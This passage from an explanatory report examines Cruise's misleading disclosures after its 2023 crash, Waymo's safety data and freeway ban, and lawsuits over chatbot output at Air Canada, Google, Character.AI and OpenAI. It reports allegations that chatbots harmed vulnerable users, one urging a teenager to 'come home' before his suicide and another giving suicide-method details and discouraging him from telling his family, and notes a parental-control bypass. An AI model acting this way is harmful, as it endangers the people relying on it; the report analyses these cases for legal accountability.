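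Cruise already had evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and the photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., though Quinn Emanuel could not establish whether anyone opened them. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told the 77 people then in the channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where this was discussed. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, told six other senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. A link to the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, reached the channel at 6:28. The file had been ready for four hours, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until the car had uploaded all its other data.

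By then Cruise had been telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. Senior leaders discussed correcting this account and decided not to. The press team kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at about the moment of impact. The head of communications thought Cruise had no obligation to give the press such information.

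Around midday, engineers asked the leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. But the recall record at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems and software going back to October 2021. Cruise's cars with the fault carried passengers in San Francisco for another three weeks.

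### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise contacted officials within hours and met most of them the next day. Its staff reasoned that "the video speaks for itself", so they planned to play it in full and answer questions.

| Audience on 3 October | What they saw | Did Cruise tell them about the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, with connection problems | No |
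| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept freezing or going blank before the dragging; Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: nearly all the Cruise staff present recalled the full video, with glitches; the DMV recalled one that ended when the car first stopped | No |
| Public Utilities Commission, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; Cruise's employee says he offered the video, and the commission's analyst says he did not | No |
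| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, without problems | Yes, when they asked |

At the last meeting, where the video worked, a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. This suggests that officials at the earlier meetings would have asked the same question if the video had worked for them. Two of the Cruise staff had never seen the full video before, and one compared seeing the car move off to a "jolt of lightning".

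Cruise's staff knew that the earlier showings of the video had gone wrong. One of its lawyers, Andrew Rubenstein, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out in the NHTSA meeting just before the car started moving again. Nobody called NHTSA to explain. According to second-hand accounts, somebody at the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video file until 13 October.

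### What Cruise's lawyers did

Cruise's in-house lawyers helped prepare the briefings. Notes from the meeting before the NHTSA call show that the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and expected that Cruise would have to explain it. Wood had an explanation ready in case the officials asked, but they didn't know to ask because the video was faulty.

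The written reports are harder to excuse, because they didn't depend on an internet connection. NHTSA requires a company to describe, within a day, what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left this to a paralegal, who later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent his draft to Rubenstein, Fenrick and a communications director. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody suggested adding that the car had dragged her. A second report, ten days after the crash, listed no updates, and no lawyer reviewed it. Only the third report mentioned the dragging, after GM had pressed Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, to correct the record. Rubenstein had argued that a correction was unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover the dragging.

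Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the rule required them to report only the collision itself. The firm rejected that reading, which is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". The clearest case for holding lawyers responsible is when they knowingly approve a document that hides a danger. The first report comes close to that, although Quinn Emanuel did not find that any of the lawyers meant to mislead NHTSA. In-house lawyers also stopped one falsehood, but late, when one of them told the press team on 13 October that it could no longer say the car had come to a complete stop.

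Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had relied too heavily on an engineer and a paralegal for work that belonged to senior lawyers and government affairs staff. It recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a safety chief or senior engineer approve every future crash report. That seems a sound rule, because together they would understand what the car did and what the law requires.

### What a company's own investigation can establish

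Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, judgement and coordination, and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The record was the one-day report that the paralegal had drafted.

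These two accounts do not quite contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel's wording leaves open the possibility that somebody intended to mislead. Its best argument against a cover-up was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same afternoon and showed it to the city's officials, which Cruise would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the video from the DMV. This is good evidence that Cruise did not plan from the start to conceal the dragging, but weaker evidence about people who knew by midday that the video had failed and still left the dragging out of a written report. The admission also has limits. Cruise made it to avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence about anyone's state of mind.

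Investigators hired by a company are well placed to reconstruct a timeline because they can read private messages and question staff within weeks. Quinn Emanuel published several exchanges that embarrassed its own client. But the firm did not interview the regulators, so it had only one side's memories of the disputed DMV meeting. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not determine which video he had played. Some contractors who had been at the scene or had monitored the car remotely refused to talk or did not reply, in several cases after Cruise had laid them off. The firm's brief did not cover whether Cruise's cars were safe.

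Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM jointly, and both had a lot to lose from a finding of intent. The firm observed in a footnote that Cruise operated largely independently of GM, which may well be true but is also useful to GM. The report is therefore most reliable where it quotes documents and least reliable on motives, though none of this means that the lawyers shaded their conclusions. Exponent's work has a similar limit because it relied on data from Cruise, and the public version has many deletions to protect confidential business information.

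The report carries a notice of legal privilege, and outsiders might never have read it if a judge at the Public Utilities Commission had not ordered Cruise in January 2024 to attach it to its settlement papers. Federal prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for making the findings public and for sharing some privileged documents with them, so a company in this position has something to gain from openness. In notes on the report, Luu argues that much of the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies. If so, regulators should probably expect the next company to behave the same way unless they ask for specific facts in writing.

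### The penalties and GM's withdrawal

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver. It said the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet could not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and that Cruise had failed to disclose that the car moved again after stopping. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled its software.

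The Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and of misleading the public about having done so. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, when the fine could have been $1.5 million. The commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports, according to The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules, according to CarPro. The agreement with federal prosecutors required Cruise to pay another $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and submit annual reports. If Cruise broke the agreement within three years, the prosecutors could revive the charge.

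Cruise's three fines totaled about $2.1 million, and all were for what it had told the authorities, not for dragging the woman. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. Both sums are small compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise since 2016, so the suspension was a much heavier penalty.

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the next month Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators left the company. Cruise later resumed testing with safety drivers but never restarted its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop paying for robotaxi development, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its own cars.

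### Waymo's safety figures

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer, including crashes that were someone else's fault. The reductions are 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

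These percentages depend heavily on the human baseline, which Waymo builds in several steps:

1. It takes police crash records and estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars that have each driven 100 miles hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving. Counting crashes would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.
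3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because the police never hear about roughly 32% of them.

The last step corrects for under-reporting with an estimate based on national data, but under-reporting may differ from city to city. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink, but only to about 74%.

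The location weighting is harder for an outsider to judge. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but its human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human driving are annual averages. Its baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer, but a sober, attentive driver would be a more demanding comparison.

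The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The IIHS examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the rest to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

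Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The data is too limited to compare deaths reliably. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have covered, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck. The serious injury figures also depend on police reports that Waymo has to request, and it marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived. The figures count only crashes, so they do not show how often a car blocks an ambulance or stops in the middle of a junction, as many did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

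Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets. We cannot make the same calculation for Cruise. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, some with a person supervising, but did not have the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

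### The freeway bar and the recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV decided that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. The ban covers testing as well as passenger rides, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

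The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already forced Waymo to halt freeway rides once in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

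Waymo's safety record does not resolve the DMV's concern, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and the injury figures do not include cars that enter a road closure without hitting anyone. A regulator should be able to act before a car hits a road worker. One can consistently think that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and that the DMV was right to keep them off freeways.

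Waymo's recalls point to a risk that average crash rates can hide. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same awkwardly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and the company recalled its software. It issued another software recall in December 2025, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two more safety recalls on the same day and had no fix yet for one of them. A recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage, so once a company knows what to change, it can quickly correct a fault across the whole fleet.

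### Did openness earn Waymo its public trust?

Cruise seems to have failed because it hid a crash, and Waymo to have succeeded because it published its data. Waymo itself seems to believe at least that publishing data helps. The Verge described Waymo's data page, launched in 2024, as an attempt to win over the public, which polls showed was turning against driverless cars.

National polls give this explanation little support. In the yearly survey by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers who said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before Cruise's crash and so before the company misled anyone. It fell to 66% in early 2024, just after the scandal, and to 61% in 2025. However, the survey covers the technology in general, and many respondents had probably never seen a driverless taxi.

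Opinion in San Francisco changed much more. Polls of voters by GrowSF, a local political group friendly to the technology industry, found that support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Waymo's openness could have contributed, but Waymo (2023) had already published an account of the collisions in its first million driverless miles that February, months before the first poll. Between the two polls, Cruise's cars left the streets and Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city. Residents who ride in the cars without incident, or cross in front of them every morning, learn something about them without reading crash data. Familiarity therefore seems the better explanation for the local change.

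Ride numbers follow a similar pattern but are a poor measure of trust. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and to more than half a million by November 2026. Much of that growth came from adding cars and cities. Ride numbers also count only people who choose to get in, not the pedestrians and cyclists who share the road with the cars whether they trust them or not. Cruise's rides fell to zero because the DMV suspended them, so the drop doesn't show whether its customers would have stayed.

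Other differences between the companies could explain their different outcomes. Waymo had not had a crash as gruesome as Cruise's, which may be partly due to better software and partly to luck, since the Nissan's driver set off Cruise's crash. Waymo had also expanded more cautiously at first, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco two years later. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and within about two years was working on Phoenix and Austin and exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In August 2023, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. On the morning after the October crash, Cruise was due to meet the DMV's director about expanding again.

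Money mattered as well. Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless car company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal, so GM might have given up on Cruise in any case. Alphabet has been willing to fund Waymo for much longer.

Candour made a clearer difference with regulators. Cruise's failure to disclose was one of the DMV's two reasons for suspending it and the basis of every fine. The DMV might have restricted the cars even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, because the software fault was real. But Cruise could then have offered a recall and a fix at once, and would have had far better relations with the officials judging the fix. In 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways and left the rest of its service running. Waymo's openness may have contributed to this narrower penalty, since a regulator can more easily restrict one part of a service when it trusts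 what the company says about the rest, but the incidents were also milder.

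## What a chatbot says: Air Canada, Google and the lawsuits over users' deaths

Cruise paid fines for what its employees told the authorities. A chatbot produces statements that no employee wrote or checked, so a court first has to decide whose statements they are. In disputes about money and reputation, a Canadian tribunal and a German court both held that the company offering the system to the public was responsible. The American lawsuits over users' deaths are harder for the families, who also have to prove that a chatbot's words or design caused a death.

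### Air Canada's refund policy

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week of buying the first ticket. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay.

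The case went to an online small claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five steps:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was wrong.
3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
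4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, by booking last-minute flights at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages. (He added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.)

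Hedley (2024), in an email to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and did not say what kind of chatbot it had used. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The decision is still useful because Rivers did not need to know this to hold Air Canada liable. A deployer is responsible for its website, whatever technology produces the text. But he based liability on carelessness, so an airline that could show it had tested its chatbot's answers about refunds might have a defence.

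California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers rejected. Under the state law AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Google's summaries

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, describe other people and draw on other people's websites, so Google had a better argument than Air Canada that the words were not its own.

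The dispute began in January 2026, when someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It confused the publisher and a subsidiary with unrelated firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, mentioned neither company.

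In a judgment dated 28 May and widely reported in June, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google's main defence was that it merely ran a search engine. German courts have long held that search engines need to act against other people's content only when someone points out an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three reasons for refusing to extend that protection. The overview summarised the results in its own words and structure. It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over those claims, because the website owners had never made them.

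The court also rejected four other defences:

- **Users know that AI makes mistakes and can follow the links.** German press law already protects people from false front-page headlines, even if the article inside corrects them. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.
- **Liability would make search engines unworkable.** Ordinary links already make the web usable, and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.
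- **Free speech.** The court classed the main accusation as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh. But this opinion rested on false facts and came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in expressing it carried less weight.
- **The text had disappeared.** A similar text had come up on 10 February, eight days after the publishers complained, and Google could not rule out that it would return.

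The publishers lost on two points. The first was a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second was an accusation that readers might infer from the overview but that it did not contain.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability unusual. The theory's reach is still uncertain. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, which does not require proof of fault, whereas a claim for damages under the same part of the German civil code would. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because these publishers had complained by email and through Google's form. That question matters a great deal to developers, who can manage to correct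 a particular falsehood on request but might not be able to check every answer in advance.

Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026) and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary at issue was not false. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich ruling with another German decision that took a different approach, although both depended on whether the output counted as the provider's own statement.

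A Georgia state court gave warnings more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. In the Munich case, by contrast, the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and anyone thinking of buying from the publisher could have seen it.

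### Garcia: a chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app within months and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He saw a therapist who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He had told one character that he loved it. In February 2024, that character urged him to "come home" to it, and he killed himself moments later.

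Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, as well as its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. As in the Workday case, the court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

Character Technologies argued that the app was a service rather than a product, so strict product liability could not apply. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, parents have failed to hold the makers of violent video games liable for killings. Conway separated the content of the conversations from the design of the app. Garcia complained about sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content,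 and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and typing. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned these design choices. A Florida court had reasoned similarly in a case about a driver who hit someone, allegedly while distracted by Lyft's app.

The distinction between a chatbot's design and what it says is sensible but hard to maintain. An age check is clearly a design feature. A character's tendency to express love is partly design, but users experience it entirely through words, and a jury would struggle to separate the effect of how the character talks from the effect of what it says. The EU's revised product liability rules define software as a product, which avoids the preliminary dispute over whether it is one.

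The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at this stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI tool. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the heartbreaking facts and the new technology had "flummoxed" Conway. The criticism has some force, since people read a chatbot's answers for information and ideas. But even if the output is speech, the Constitution doesn't necessarily protect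 a company that leaves out age checks.

### How the case reached Google

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA, but Google did not run the company. Garcia alleged that Google refused, for safety reasons, to release LaMDA, that the founders left and started Character.AI in 2021, and that Google later supplied the specialised computing the company needed. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

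Conway allowed two theories against Google. Under the first, Google was a *component manufacturer*, which is liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped to build the part into a product and this made the product defective. The alleged defect was the humanlike manner of the app's underlying model. Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used similar, publicly available technology, but Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing.

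The second theory was *aiding and abetting*, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees who had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter in 2023 over its use by terrorists, but Twitter had offered them the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

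Google's own research helped Garcia's case because she could use it to argue that Google knew of the danger. The research would not have hurt Google if the company had refused to help anyone else release such a product. Companies might still conclude that they should study less or, like Workday, put the research under legal privilege. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* quotes a spokesperson who said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

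According to ABC 17 News, a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. Garcia's settlement ended her case before a jury could hear the evidence or an appeals court could review Conway's rulings on products and speech.

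### Raine: the allegations about GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August in a state court in San Francisco. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that it gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help draft a note, and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

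Much of the complaint is about design, as in *Garcia*. The Raines allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to remember personal details, agree with users, imitate empathy and keep conversations going. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. By contrast, they say, ChatGPT was trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright. In October 2025 they added the claim that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on suicide in the year before Adam's death, by telling the model to stay in such conversations rather than refuse.

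The Raines' other central allegation is that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 that employees felt pressed to finish the tests in a week, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI responded that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

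Even if the testing was rushed, the parents still have to connect it with Adam's death. The Post's story mainly concerned tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. Those tests would not have found a problem with how a model responds to a distressed teenager over several months. The more relevant allegation is that OpenAI tested responses to self-harm with single messages rather than long conversations. In a blog post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

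OpenAI denied liability in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that, to the extent the death could be attributed to any cause, it was at least partly due to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. They also told users not to rely on the output as their only source of information. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told it he had increased his dose of a medicine known to carry a risk of suicidal thoughts in young people.

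Many more families have sued since. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A Lebanese father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medicine that kept her alive. In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits, two of them over psychological harm rather than death.

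Eight states also filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of their claims resemble those about teenagers and social media that states settled with Meta in August. In November, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families' appearance in court, it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths. The Character.AI settlements are the nearest precedent for how such cases end, but a settlement does not establish that a company was at fault.

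### What the families have to prove

| Step | The families' argument | The companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The claim concerns the app's design | A chatbot is a service, and its output consists of ideas |
| Defect | Safer designs were possible, such as age checks or ending dangerous conversations | The chatbot had safeguards and repeatedly recommended help |
| Causation | The design deepened the user's despair and kept others from helping | The user was already ill and chose to act |
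| Foreseeability | The company knew that vulnerable people and children used it | The user broke the terms of use |
| Free speech | Design choices are not speech, and a model expresses nothing | Users have a right to receive the output |
| Platform immunity | The company's own model wrote the words | US law protects online services from liability for other people's content |

California, where the OpenAI cases are, has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. On that test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. According to the post on Goldman's blog, a bias towards telling people what they want to hear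 is "currently inherent" in generative AI. If so, a family will find it hard to point to a model without the flaw. But families can still argue that the product should have had safeguards around the model, such as ending a conversation after repeated warnings.

OpenAI's misuse defence looks weak on foreseeability. A company that offers a free chatbot for homework should expect teenagers to use it without asking their parents, and some of them to be suicidal. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people if it has 800 million weekly users. California also generally lets minors withdraw from contracts, so the terms of use may not bind them. In *Garcia*, Conway held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, even though they never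 had custody of Sewell in the way a hospital has custody of a patient.

Causation is the hardest thing for families to prove. The same 1.2 million people a week include many who were suicidal before they opened the app, and some of them would have died anyway. Courts have traditionally regarded suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the link to someone else's carelessness unless, for example, the carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse. California courts have been more willing to find a link when the defendant meant to cause serious distress. Families therefore have to show that a particular omission made a difference, and a distressing transcript is not enough to do that. The easiest omission to explain may be the failure to warn or alert parents. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier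 suicidal thoughts is serious but not a complete answer, because a product can make an existing illness worse.

The immunity in the last row comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service is not the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It protects a forum from liability for a user's post. OpenAI claimed this immunity against the Raines, while Character Technologies relied mainly on free speech. The law does not protect a company that helped to create the information, and a chatbot's answer is usually new text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would probably fall outside the law. That seems right for the conversations in these cases, for much the same reason that the Munich court gave. A chatbot that only quoted a website would have a better claim to immunity.

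A free speech defense is also hard to combine with a Section 230 defense. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, so it does not cover a chatbot's answer if that answer is the company's own expression. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok, which had recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a girl who then died. Developers can avoid some of this tension by relying on users' right to receive the output, as Character Technologies did, rather than on their own right to speak.

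### What the companies changed

Ars Technica could not find the chatbot on Air Canada's website just after the ruling in February 2024. Google's overviews about the Munich publisher later included a warning not to confuse it with a dubious company of a similar kind. But the publishers had needed lawyers to get that correction, and it covered only one search.

Character Technologies changed much more. After Garcia sued in October 2024, it introduced a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This ban is a stronger measure than training the characters to be more careful because it doesn't depend on recognising a crisis, though the company must find out which users are under 18. After the settlement, the company and the families' lawyers promised to keep working together on young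 people's safety.

In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls that let parents limit features and receive an alert if the system detects a possible crisis. It also began estimating users' ages, sent sensitive conversations to more careful models, and in February 2026 withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its own tests suggest that some of this worked. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test on such conversations, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5.

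Outside tests that autumn were less encouraging. A Washington Post columnist got around the parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two models, and judged 53% of the original GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had not tested the October update. To find out whether fewer users come to harm, researchers would need to go beyond scoring answers and follow what happens to people after such conversations. OpenAI holds most of the data for that.

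## Legal advice inside a company: Meta's chatbot rules

Meta develops its own chatbots and deploys them on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Its lawyers were among the staff who approved what the chatbots could say to children, whereas most of the lawyers in the earlier cases, such as those who reviewed Cruise's crash report, became involved after something had gone wrong. Researchers at Meta have also accused its lawyers of limiting studies of how its other products affect young people, and courts have disagreed about whether the lawyers' advice can stay secret.

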